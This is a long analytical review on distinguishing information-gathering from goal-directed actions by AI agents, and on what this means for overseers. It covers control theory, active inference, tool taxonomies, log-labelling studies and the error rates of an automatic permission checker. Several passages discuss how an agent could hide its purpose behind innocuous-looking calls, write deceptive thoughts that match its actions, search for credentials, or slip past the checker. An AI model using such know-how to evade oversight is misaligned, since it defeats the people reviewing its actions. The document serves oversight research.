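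As Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, a controller of an uncertain process must direct the process towards the objective and also disturb it enough to learn how it behaves. Too much disturbance, however, defeats the point of controlling the process. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step, can find the best balance in theory, but the calculation is usually too large to carry out.

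In a simulation in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), the controller of an unstable system stayed inactive for three time steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its signal for one step and quickly learned the unknown parameters. Someone reading only the record of inputs might mistake this good probing for idleness followed by a malfunction.

In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse identified when probing is useless. Roughly, a control has no dual effect if earlier inputs do not affect the remaining uncertainty about the system's state. For a standard class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they linked this condition to certainty equivalence, under which the best controller treats its estimate of the state as if it were true, and so gains nothing by probing. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) later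 considered probing alongside the value of information.

Corva reports that Derpich and Yüksel found a flaw in the proof of this link, and a counterexample in which inputs affect the remaining uncertainty but the best controller can still act as if its estimate were true. An input can therefore improve what a controller knows even if the controller didn't choose it for that reason. The dual effect is a property of the system, so an engineer can check for it without knowing the purpose of any particular controller.

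### Two terms in one formula

In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, Kirsh and Maglio's two words name two terms of an equation. The theory describes perception and action as ways of minimising a quantity called free energy. Wei traces the version for choosing actions, expected free energy, to work by Karl Friston and colleagues in 2015. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, give a form for a single action a that amounts to

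G(a) = −E[ln pref(o′)] − E[D(q(s′ | o′, a) ‖ q(s′ | a))]

Here o′ is the next observation, and s′ is the hidden state of the world at that point. The agent's predictions are written q, and E is an average over the observations the agent expects if it takes action a. The agent prefers actions with a low G.

The average in the first term, E[ln pref(o′)], is the pragmatic value. The probability distribution pref represents the agent's goals by giving high probability to observations the agent wants. Its logarithm is something like a utility, close to 0 for the most desired observations and very negative for unwanted ones.

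The average in the second term is the epistemic value. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the agent's belief about the hidden state after the observation with its belief before. An action has high epistemic value if the agent expects the observation to change that belief a lot. Both terms carry a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks both preferred observations and informative ones.

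In a small example from Corva, an agent estimates its position on a line and can either stay at 0 or move to 2. Whichever it chooses, its uncertainty about its position before the next reading has a variance of 2. If the sensor is equally noisy everywhere, both actions yield the same expected information, so the epistemic term cannot influence the choice. If the variance of the sensor's noise is instead 1 + x² at position x, staying gives ½ ln((2 + 1)/1) ≈ 0.55 nats of information, and moving gives ½ ln((2 + 5)/5) ≈ 0.17. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Where the agent goes now affects how much it expects to learn, as when a person walks closer to a sign to read it. Corva argues that, for agents of this type, introducing epistemic value is the same as introducing a dual effect.

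Epistemic value in this formula differs from Howard's value of information, although *The graphical brain*, a paper by Friston and colleagues, lists "value of information" among the names for epistemic value. In the directory example, reading the records removes all the uncertainty, so its epistemic value is 0.50 nats, even if the user has forbidden the agent to delete anything. Howard's measure drops from 8 to 0 under that ban because the agent no longer has a decision that the records could improve.

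Wei proves that expected information gain sets an upper limit on how much an agent benefits from updating its beliefs. The lower limit is zero, however much the agent learns. An agent that values information for its own sake may therefore be "distracted" from its task, in Wei's word, unless the designer makes rewards large enough to outweigh the value it places on information. Such an agent may read far more than its task requires without having a hidden plan for what it finds.

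The same theory can treat thinking as an action. Rats sometimes stop at a junction in a maze and look both ways before choosing a path. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) simulated this behaviour in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* with an agent that could pause to retrieve a memory of earlier trials, which they modelled as an epistemic action. The simulated rat paused in early trials, stopped pausing as it grew confident about the reward's location, and began again when the reward moved. The simulations show that the theory can produce the pattern seen in rats, but not that rats do this calculation.

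Even plans without a pause had some epistemic value in the simulations, because the agent learns something from finding or missing a reward. To calculate either value, Pezzulo and colleagues had to give the agent a model of the task, beliefs about its current state and a value for its goals.

### Diagrams of incentives

An overseer can ask what an agent's design gives it reason to learn or influence, instead of looking at what the agent did. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for the utility it should maximise, and nodes for other relevant variables. Arrows show what causes what, and arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

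The test for value of information applies to a variable that the decision does not affect. The analyst adds an arrow from the variable to the decision, as if the agent could observe it. The variable can have value of information if it is still statistically connected to the utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. For example, suppose a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's high school affects the quality of their education and therefore their grades, while gender is assumed to affect neither. The model then has an incentive to use the applicant's school but not their gender.

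A different test identifies instrumental control incentives, which an agent has when it can gain utility by influencing a variable. A diagram allows such an incentive if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. For a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks, one path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks, so the system may gain by manipulating those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The path through the user's changed opinions then no longer leads to utility.

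In the directory example, the variable for whether a service depends on it has value of information for the decision to delete the directory. The variable for whether the service keeps running lies on a path from the deletion to the payoff, so the diagram allows a control incentive. If the designer had left outages out of the payoff, deleting the directory might still stop the service, but the diagram would show no incentive to stop it. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive, even when every optimal agent would cause them, so the definition separates an action's purpose from its effects.

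The test for value of information fits probes less well, because it excludes anything the decision affects, and a probe reveals something the agent has brought about. An earlier version of the 2021 paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), notes that an agent can have an incentive to intervene on a variable to get better information. The 2021 paper covers this possibility with a test for "value of control". For instance, an agent might gain from switching on access records because they would improve its later decision about the directory.

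The 2021 results cover diagrams with a single decision, so to study a read followed by a deletion, an analyst has to treat the whole plan as one choice or fix the agent's later behaviour in advance. The tests also show only that an incentive is possible for some set of probabilities and payoffs, not that it exists for the actual ones or how strong it is. An agent that is 99.9% sure the directory is unused has the same diagram as one that is 80% sure, although only the second should spend effort checking.

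### What an overseer would need to know

| Account | Beliefs required | Goals required | Whether an overseer has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The probability the agent gives to each possibility | A payoff for each outcome and a cost for looking | Rarely; a user's request seldom includes numbers |
| POMDP | The starting belief, the model of the world and every observation | A reward for each action in each state, and how far ahead the agent plans | At best the observations, if the log includes tool outputs |
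| Dual control | The controller's estimate and its uncertainty | The cost the controller minimises | Yes for many engineered controllers; no for a language model |
| Active inference | A model of the task and beliefs about the current state | Preferred observations and their weight against information | Only if the overseer built the agent this way |
| Causal influence diagram | What causes what, and what the agent observes, but no probabilities | Which variables count towards utility | Partly, if the overseer designed the task |

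An engineer who builds a controller writes down its estimates and costs and can look them up later. A language-model agent gets its goal from a user in a few sentences, and an ordinary log does not record its beliefs as probabilities. Everitt and colleagues note that the causal structure often follows from the design of the agent and its objective. This makes the diagram the most realistic option for an overseer, although it is also the least informative about any one call.

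In their standard forms, all these accounts describe an agent that has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports. Such an agent gains nothing by sorting a spreadsheet or writing a reminder, which are the actions that Kirsh and Maglio's precise definition covers. The pause to remember in the maze simulations comes closest to such an action, but only because Pezzulo and colleagues treated memory as another place to look for information.

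### Acquiring, transforming and probing

Liu and colleagues include the missing actions by letting the value of evidence depend on who uses it. They divide epistemic actions for language-model agents into acquiring, transforming and probing. An agent acquires evidence when it asks a clarifying question or opens another product page before buying. It transforms evidence when it changes a viewpoint or breaks a total into its parts. It probes when it creates a response that did not exist before, for example by building a circuit to test whether a material conducts electricity.

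Their main illustration is a Rubik's Cube. Turning the whole cube reveals a hidden face without changing the puzzle, whereas turning one layer changes it. Reasoning about the visible face cannot reveal the colours on the hidden one. For the agent on the server, reading the access records would be acquiring, sorting them by date would be transforming, and blocking the directory would be probing.

The agent should choose the epistemic action e that maximises

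E[V_π(I_e) | I, e] − c(e)

In this rule, I is the evidence the agent has now, I_e is the evidence it would have after e, and c(e) is the cost of e. V_π is the expected value of the decision that this particular agent, π, would then make. The agent can also commit at once, which has zero cost and leaves its evidence unchanged. In the directory example, the rule gives 7 for the read, 4 for the probe and 0 for committing at once.

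Liu and colleagues credit the rule to Howard. They add an emphasis on which actions are available, since an agent that estimates value perfectly still cannot choose an action its tools do not support. Sorting the records can now have positive value, because a particular agent may miss a pattern in unsorted records that a perfect reasoner would see.

They also suggest that privacy and safety may be constraints instead of costs. If the probe's risk of causing an outage is a cost, a large enough benefit will justify the probe. If the user's permission is a constraint, an agent without it must ask or leave the directory alone, however much it could learn.

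Their statement that an action's surface form does not reveal its purpose follows from the rule, because the value of e depends on I, V_π and the available alternatives, none of which appears in the call. They therefore want agents to log the evidence they expect from an action. The paper is conceptual. It proposes a benchmark that would vary the available epistemic actions while holding the model and task fixed, but it reports no experiments. The claim about purpose therefore rests only on argument, and an example with two agents and one command is enough to test it.

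### Two agents, one call

Agent A is the agent from the directory example, without access to the records. It runs `chmod 000 reports`, which blocks ordinary programs from using the directory, and watches for failures. The command is worth 4 to the agent: 8 from the information and −4 from the expected harm and other drawbacks. If the agent could not see the result, the command would be worth −4 and the agent would not run it.

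Agent B runs `chmod 000 reports` to keep other programs out of the directory, because its user wants nobody to write there while a backup runs. B does not want to delete anything. Preventing changes during the backup is worth 8, and the expected cost and harm again total 4, so the call has a net value of 4 to B whether or not B sees the result.

A's call is epistemic and B's is pragmatic, and anyone who knew the agents' beliefs and payoffs could show this exactly. But the two calls have the same commands, the same immediate effects and the same net value to the agent making them. A program given only the call must label both the same way, so it will mislabel one of them. More training data or a better model would not help, because the inputs are identical.

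This argument rules out certainty, but a good guess may still be possible. If 95 out of 100 such calls came from agents running backups, a program that always answered "pragmatic" would be right 95% of the time. That accuracy would hold only as long as the mix of agents stayed the same. An agent that wanted to hide its purpose could also choose calls that are usually made for innocent reasons.

The rest of the log may help more, since the users' requests or the next calls A and B make might distinguish them. If nothing fails, A deletes the directory, while B waits for the backup and restores access. An overseer can use these later calls when reviewing the log afterwards, but not when deciding whether to approve the first call before it runs.

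Even with the whole log, an overseer may not be able to tell whether an action was meant to gather information. Another agent, C, could have already decided to delete the directory and block access first so that no program is writing to it during the deletion. If nothing fails, A and C make the same two calls in the same order. If something failed, A would restore access, but C would delete the directory anyway. One successful run contains no evidence of this difference, although C is much more dangerous than A.

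An overseer could look for the difference by running the agent on a copy of the server where a service does depend on the directory. The Tetris researchers did something similar when they compared how often players turned ambiguous and unambiguous pieces. Such a test takes time and requires a realistic copy, and it is informative only if the agent behaves on the copy as it would on the real server.

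Someone who knows an agent's goal can often rule out some explanations of a call, as Kirsh and Maglio did when explaining why Tetris players move pieces to the wall. An overseer who suspects that the agent has a different goal from the one the user gave it cannot rule out explanations this way.

Some questions about the call do not depend on the agent's goal. A, B and C all cut off any service that uses the directory, so an overseer can ask whether the user permitted that without knowing which agent is making the call.

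## Attempts to label agents' tools and logged steps

Most attempts to classify what agents do start from their tools, because a tool has a name and a written description, whereas nobody has to write down the purpose of a call. Other researchers have labelled individual calls or the steps in coding agents' logs. Their labels, such as "perception", "explore" and "action", often sound like Kirsh and Maglio's distinction. But people and programs usually assign these labels based on the tool or command, so they are better evidence of what agents did than of why.

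### Perception, reasoning and action

The taxonomy that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in August 2025 sorts tools by "Purpose" into perception, reasoning and action. Action tools let a model directly affect the environment. "Purpose" here refers to what a tool is generally for, which may differ from what an agent uses it for in a particular call.

Several tools fit their categories awkwardly. A sandboxed code interpreter counts as action, even though it runs code in isolation to keep it from affecting anything else. Calculators count as reasoning, so an agent adding up figures is reasoning if it uses a calculator but acting if it writes code. Simulations also count as reasoning, but simulations with several agents count as action.

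Memory is also classed as reasoning. This agrees with Kirsh and Maglio, who count leaving oneself a reminder as an epistemic action. But overseers can't assume that everything labeled "reasoning" changes nothing, because saving a memory writes data that may influence the agent later. Logging in is classed as action, even though an agent may log in only to read something. Internal databases are classed as perception, although some database tools can also change records.

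NIST's other table classifies systems by write access and trust in the environment, and it has a middle category for constrained writing. Deep research on the open web counts as read-only access in an untrusted environment, while a coding agent in a trusted repository has write access in a trusted environment. A sandboxed interpreter is easier to place in this table because the sandbox constrains what it can write. The table comes closer to classifying effects, but it covers what a system can do rather than what it does, and an agent with write access may spend an hour only reading.

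Participants in the workshop behind the taxonomy also considered sorting tools by risk, reliability, the form in which agents use them, how easy they are to monitor, and how much initiative the agent has. For risk, they asked whether an action is reversible and whether its effects last. They did not settle on one scheme. A tool's risk depends partly on where it is deployed, and some participants suggested combining several classifications.

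### A model labels 177,436 tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used NIST's three groups to classify 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers package one or more tools in an MCP server, and Stein found 19,388 such servers on the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery.

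Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each tool using its name, description and expected inputs, along with a summary of the server, and replied with a category number or "None". Stein calls the three groups levels of "direct impact" and defines action tools as those that directly modify external environments. This definition is closer to effects than NIST's "purposes", but the examples are mostly the same, and sandboxed code is still classed as action.

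Fourteen people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning checked Claude's labels by labelling tools themselves, without seeing its answers. This is a stricter test than asking people whether a model's answer seems acceptable. According to Stein's main text, each person labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with Claude 81% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7.

Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

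κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of items on which two labellers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random, using each label as often as the group does overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, labellers who called 50.6% of tools perception, 13.4% reasoning and 36.0% action would agree by chance on about 40% of tools (0.506² + 0.134² + 0.360² ≈ 0.40). Agreement of 81% would then give a kappa of (0.81 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.68.

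A kappa of 0.7 is respectable, but it is unclear what it measures. Stein describes it as agreement with Claude in one place and as agreement among the validators in another. According to the appendix, six of the 14 people labelled servers and eight labelled tools, so the result for tools may be based on eight people. Each server took the label of its most consequential tool, and agreement on servers was 78%, with a kappa of 0.5.

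Labellers had more trouble deciding whether a server was narrow, such as one for a single payment service, or general, such as a web browser. Six people agreed with Claude on 72% of servers, which is weak because chance alone produces at least 50% agreement when there are two labels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.3.

High agreement also does not make a label right about a particular call, because the validators read descriptions of tools rather than records of agents using them. Even if they all gave `chmod` the same label, it would not distinguish an agent that blocks access to a directory to see what fails from one that does so to protect a backup.

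### Downloads are not calls

Half the published tools were for perception, but action tools accounted for most downloads.

| Label | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Stein uses downloads as a proxy for use and reports that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the shift mainly to general tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer.

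Download counts measure how often a package is installed, not how often agents call its tools. A developer might install a server once and call it thousands of times, or install it on a new virtual machine each morning and hardly use it. The counts also leave out cached copies and servers that run remotely. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data and warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

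The calculation then counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server has one tool that reads files and three that change them. Each installation adds one use of a perception tool and three uses of action tools, so action tools account for 75% of the counted uses. If agents read nine files for every change they made, action tools would account for 10% of actual calls.

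The overall trend also depends heavily on a few popular servers. Thirteen servers accounted for 79.3% of downloads on NPM, a registry for JavaScript packages, and 13 accounted for 42.9% on PyPI, the equivalent for Python. If Claude mislabelled the tools on one of these servers, the trend could change noticeably.

No single label fits a general tool such as a browser, which an agent may use to open a news article or to confirm a purchase. The taxonomy counts website interaction as action, so reading news in a browser adds to the action total, while reading the same news through a search tool adds to perception. Some of the rise from 27% to 65% may therefore come from a change in how agents read. Stein acknowledges that the method cannot classify what agents do with general tools and will become less informative as these tools spread.

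Stein's data are good evidence that developers increasingly give agents tools that can change things, but poor evidence of how often agents make such changes. Stein also did not design the labels to capture what the agents were trying to achieve.

### Labels for single calls

A click in a browser is easier to label when the labeler can see the conversation that led to it. In the study of 998,481 calls described earlier, Anthropic had Claude judge each call using context that included the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. But Anthropic could not reliably link calls from its public API into sessions, so Claude judged each call separately, without seeing what the agent did next.

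The medical records calls averaged a risk score of 4.4, well above the 2.2 average for a group that autonomously traded cryptocurrency for profit. The perception and action labels would lead one to expect the reverse, because Stein's instructions to Claude give fetching database records as an example of perception and executing a trade as an example of action. An overseer who allowed perception and reviewed action would review the trades and let the medical records calls through.

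Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and a simulated trade deserves a low score. The two averages therefore do not show that reading records is riskier than trading, but they suggest that a model asked to judge risk in context will not automatically rank reads below writes.

Claude judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible call is probably higher than 0.8%, because a task may take many calls. If irreversible calls occurred at random, about a third of tasks with 50 calls would include at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). The true share may well be lower, because irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of task.

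Some of Claude's descriptions of the groups include a purpose. In one group, with an average risk score of 6.0, the calls built backdoors "disguised as legitimate development features" for stealing access keys. Anthropic suspects that many such calls came from security evaluations. If so, the person running the agent wanted to test it rather than steal keys. Claude saw the conversation as well as the call, but a purpose that seemed obvious from both could still be wrong.

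Privacy constraints prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so nobody could check these calls the way Stein's validators checked tools. Anthropic did validate the labels against internal data where possible.

### Labelling the steps in coding agents' logs

Researchers who study coding agents usually have the whole log, so they can use the calls before and after a step to label it. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled 120 logs containing 2,822 steps, each with a thought, an action and a result. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for a program that labelled 4,000 logs. Their agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that check each fix.

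*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) encodes 9,374 logs of agents working on the same 500 problems, and *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) encodes 2,500. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) covers the largest collection, 143,209 logs from agents built on 117 models.

These studies would label some steps quite differently. For example, before fixing a bug, an agent often writes a short script that reproduces it.

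| Study | Labels | Basis for the label | Label for writing the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzenia and Pradel | Explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor, explain | The tool, or a person's reading of the step where the tool was not enough | Reproduce |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Localization, patching, validation, general | The command, the type of file, and whether a patch came earlier | Localization |
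| Mehtiyev and Assunção | 13 symbols for kinds of locating, patching and validating, plus setup and other | The command and its output | Validation |
| Shu and colleagues | Nine action types, including search, file read and file write, with separate labels for effect and phase | The type of event, and what later happened to the file | File write |
| Badertdinov and Golubev | Ten operations, including search, file reading and file mutation | The command and its output | File mutation |

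"File write" and "file mutation" describe the step's effect, while "reproduce", "localization" and "validation" describe its function in the repair. All three functional labels are reasonable because the agent writes the script to confirm that the bug exists, which helps to find the cause, and can rerun it later to test the fix. The step is epistemic in Kirsh and Maglio's terms, and it also changes the project's state.

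Liu, Chen and colleagues addressed this kind of ambiguity most directly. Two of them and the model GPT-5 independently assigned agents' actions to phases of the repair, and all three identified commands that can belong to more than one phase. An agent may run tests to find a bug or to check a fix. The command `cat` normally displays a file, but with a redirection symbol it can create or overwrite one.

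Under their rules, the label in such cases depends on context. Running tests or editing a test file counts as localization before the agent's first patch and as validation after it. Editing application code always counts as patching. Reading a file counts as localization unless it is a test file and the agent has already made a patch.

This is a sensible way to guess purpose from order, but it mislabels a common type of probe. To find a bug, an agent might add a line to the application that prints a variable, run the program to see the value, and then remove the line. The rules would label these steps patching, validation and patching, and would count any later test run as validation even if the agent had not yet attempted a fix. They would also give calls 3 and 10 in the example log the same label, because both are the same `ls` command.

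Shu and colleagues instead label each write by its effect. A write "survived" if it remains at the end of the run and was "reverted" if a later write to the same file replaced it. The probe's temporary print line would count as reverted, but so would a failed fix that the agent replaced. Because the label depends on what happens later, an overseer could not use it to decide whether to approve the edit.

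### How often labellers agree

None of these coding studies reports a figure directly comparable to Stein's kappa. Bouzenia and Pradel mapped familiar tools to categories automatically. One author labelled the remaining actions and discussed uncertain cases with colleagues. In total, 8.3% of actions fitted no category. They mention checking agreement between annotators but don't report the result. Liu, Chen and colleagues resolved disagreements by discussion, which produces one agreed set of labels but does not measure how often people would agree when labelling independently. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), which compared logs from three agents, acknowledges that even dividing a log into thoughts, actions and results may be subjective.

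Badertdinov and Golubev audited their rules on 500 actions, using six language models instead of human labellers. They accepted a reference label only when at least five models agreed on it. For the attributes below, this happened for 94% to 99% of actions.

| What the rules had to determine | Agreement with the models' consensus |
|---|---|
| Main operation, such as searching, reading or editing | 82.4% |
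| Whether the target was a test file | 77.0% |
| Whether a change created, edited or deleted something | 68.8% |
| Whether a read was direct or continued an earlier view | 96.6% |

The six models may share mistakes, and the sample was stratified, so these figures are not error rates for a typical log. The low score for types of change is still notable because it concerns the effects of actions rather than their purpose. An overseer can look up what a command does, but a program with fixed rules has to recognise the many ways of writing commands that do the same thing.

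The program around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, strongly affects which tools the model uses to edit files. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its recognised edits with the dedicated editing tool. With a generic scaffold, the same model used the editing tool for 37.0% and often wrote to files through shell commands. GPT-5.5 with the generic scaffold made 69.0% of its edits through short Python scripts and only 0.5% with the editing tool, so counting only uses of that tool would have missed nearly all of its edits.

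Rules can also go out of date. The command `sed` can edit a file or, with the option `-n`, display chosen lines. The rules as printed in Liu, Chen and colleagues treat `sed` as an editing command. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data for the generic scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 used `sed -n` for 6.9% of its file reads and Opus 5 for 57.7%. The rules, if applied literally to Opus 5, would label many reads as patches, and then label the tests that followed as validation.

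### Step patterns and success

Most of these studies labelled steps to explain why agents succeed or fail. Log length, the simplest pattern, turned out to be misleading. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* concluded that longer, more variable logs often signal failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same when they compared each agent's successes with its own failures. Failed runs were 14.0% to 111.9% longer, depending on the agent.

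But agents fail more often on hard problems, which also take more steps. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same problem, the pattern reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. This comparison also has a weakness, since the agents that succeed tend to be more capable. Run length alone is therefore a poor warning sign of failure.

The order of steps was more informative. Across 19 agents, those that made their first edit later solved more problems (a correlation of +0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps patching solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more of their steps on validation also did better (+0.50), although one agent solved 78% of problems with almost none. An agent using Claude 3 Opus typically edited at once and solved 15.1% of problems, while one using Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step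 and was among the best. Better models may both wait longer and write better fixes, so these correlations do not show that waiting causes success.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that successful runs typically moved from localization to patching to validation, and almost always ended in validation. Failed runs more often repeated phases or stopped while still localizing or patching. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4 were a partial exception, because they explored and tested so thoroughly that measures of log complexity did not distinguish their successes from their failures. In Bouzenia and Pradel's smaller sample, failed runs contained more repetition, such as one attempted fix after another.

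Agents with similar success rates can work very differently. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and whose success rates differed by at most one percentage point. In 96.7% of pairs, the agents differed reliably on at least three of six measures, such as the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests. When the researchers split one agent's runs into two halves, differences this broad appeared between the halves only 0.78% of the time.

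These differences seem to largely reflect habit. Eight measures of an agent's behaviour, none based on its success rate or the names of its tools, were enough to identify it among 111 candidates 85.1% of the time on a different set of projects. Differences in the problems the agents attempted may have made this easier. An agent's settings also affect its behaviour. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from the lowest setting to the highest they tested, its average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, and much of the increase was exploring and reading.

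This makes it harder to infer purpose from how much an agent reads. The best evidence that Tetris players were checking a piece's position was that they checked more often when a check was more useful. Mehtiyev and Assunção found no such adjustment in six representative agents, which waited about as long before editing whether the correct fix was large or small. But the size of a fix is only a rough guide to difficulty, since all 19 agents failed to solve twelve problems that needed no more than ten changes to a single file. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured difficulty by the time a person would need and found that agents did explore more on harder problems.

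Step labels can be useful for oversight even if they don't establish what each step is for. Liu, Chen and colleagues built a monitor that labelled an agent's steps during the run. If the agent tried to submit a patch without validating it, the monitor blocked the submission and sent the agent a message. It also sent messages about signs of inefficiency, such as long loops, failed actions or many steps in the same phase. On problems where earlier runs had gone badly, the monitor as a whole raised success rates by between 6.9% and 23.5%, depending on the model. It relied on the pattern and outcome of the agent's steps, not the agent's reasons for them.

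### Command or purpose

Badertdinov and Golubev state that they labelled observable behaviour and did not inspect the agents' reasoning. Mehtiyev and Assunção's symbols record the command and whether it worked, so they separate a clean edit from one that causes a syntax error, for instance, but not a fix from an experiment. Liu, Chen and colleagues use phases that come closer to describing purpose, but their program infers these from the order of steps and the type of file. They left the agents' reasoning out of the analysis because they found it hard to distinguish one piece of reasoning from another.

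Shu and colleagues offer optional labels that describe purposes, such as testing a hypothesis while debugging. A language model assigns these labels, and they may change with the model or the wording of its instructions, so the researchers left them out of their main findings. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records whether an agent dismissed a failed test or ignored it. It separates labels for behaviour visible in the log from diagnoses that also require the results of hidden tests.

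Bouzenia and Pradel made the most direct comparison between actions and stated purposes. They categorised each action and judged whether it matched the thought just before it. For example, searching for uses of a function matches the thought "I need to inspect usages" of that function. In the agent OpenHands, 1.0% of actions in successful runs failed to match, compared with 3.5% in failed runs. Another agent, RepairAgent, had at least one mismatch in 1 of 10 successful runs and 12 of 30 failed ones. During one repair, RepairAgent had a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix and continued for more than 30 further steps.

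Mismatches were rare, so reviewers who can read an agent's stated thoughts usually have a good guide to what it does next. But the study tested only whether the action fitted the stated reason, and didn't establish whether that reason was the real one. A deceptive agent could write a thought that matched its action.

The agents in these studies were fixing bugs in benchmark projects, so the researchers had little need for a label that marks a read as unauthorised. In the example log, the agent searches the developer's settings for another credential with `grep`. This step would count as a search under Bouzenia and Pradel's scheme, as locating with a search under Mehtiyev and Assunção's, and as localization under Liu, Chen and colleagues'. An ordinary search for a bug would get the same labels.

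Shu and colleagues' scheme would come closest to flagging it. The scheme labels a successful search "off-anchor" if it falls outside the files relevant to the task. On a benchmark, the relevant files are those the correct fix changes. For other logs, the researchers suggest inferring them from the edits that survived and from references in tests and imports. The label would distinguish the credential search from a search of the right file, but it would also apply to a search for a bug in the wrong file.

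## Tests of automatic permission checkers

Labeling a step "search" or "localization" does not determine whether the agent may take it. A permission checker, usually a language model, allows or blocks each proposed call in place of a human approver, without having to classify it as epistemic or pragmatic. Its miss rate is the share of actions it allowed among those it should have blocked, and its false-block rate is the share it blocked among those it should have allowed. Both rates depend on what the testers think a checker should block. Some testers judge this by what a command would do, and others by what the user had permitted.

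### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described auto mode, the automatic checker in Claude Code, in March 2026. A proposed tool call goes through up to three steps:

1. Claude Code allows the call if it uses a tool from a fixed list of tools that cannot modify state, such as those for reading files, searching text and keeping a to-do list. It also allows calls that match the user's own permission rules, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
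2. Claude Code allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes with version control.
3. All other calls go to a classifier, which was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. They include shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to lean towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the second stage reasons about it before deciding. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

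The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier should judge the script's contents. It then checks the action against more than twenty block rules, including rules against irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside and scanning credential stores. A few exceptions apply, such as installing software that the project already lists. Finally, it considers whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission.

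An agent can also delegate work to a second agent. The first agent's instruction then appears where a user's message normally would, so everything the second agent does in response seems authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent sends it.

The first two steps sort actions mainly by their effects. Auto mode treats the to-do list, an epistemic tool that stores data, as harmless. But if an agent writes branch names to a scratch file outside the project, as in the example log, the call goes to the classifier, while an edit that breaks the project's own code does not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that many state-changing actions never reached the checker in an earlier benchmark of one product.

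### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Rate measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

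The reasoning stage can only clear calls that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses. On real calls, it cleared about 95% of the filter's false blocks. It also wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the leaks that the filter had caught.

The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure for everyday use because it comes from real sessions, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic included only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

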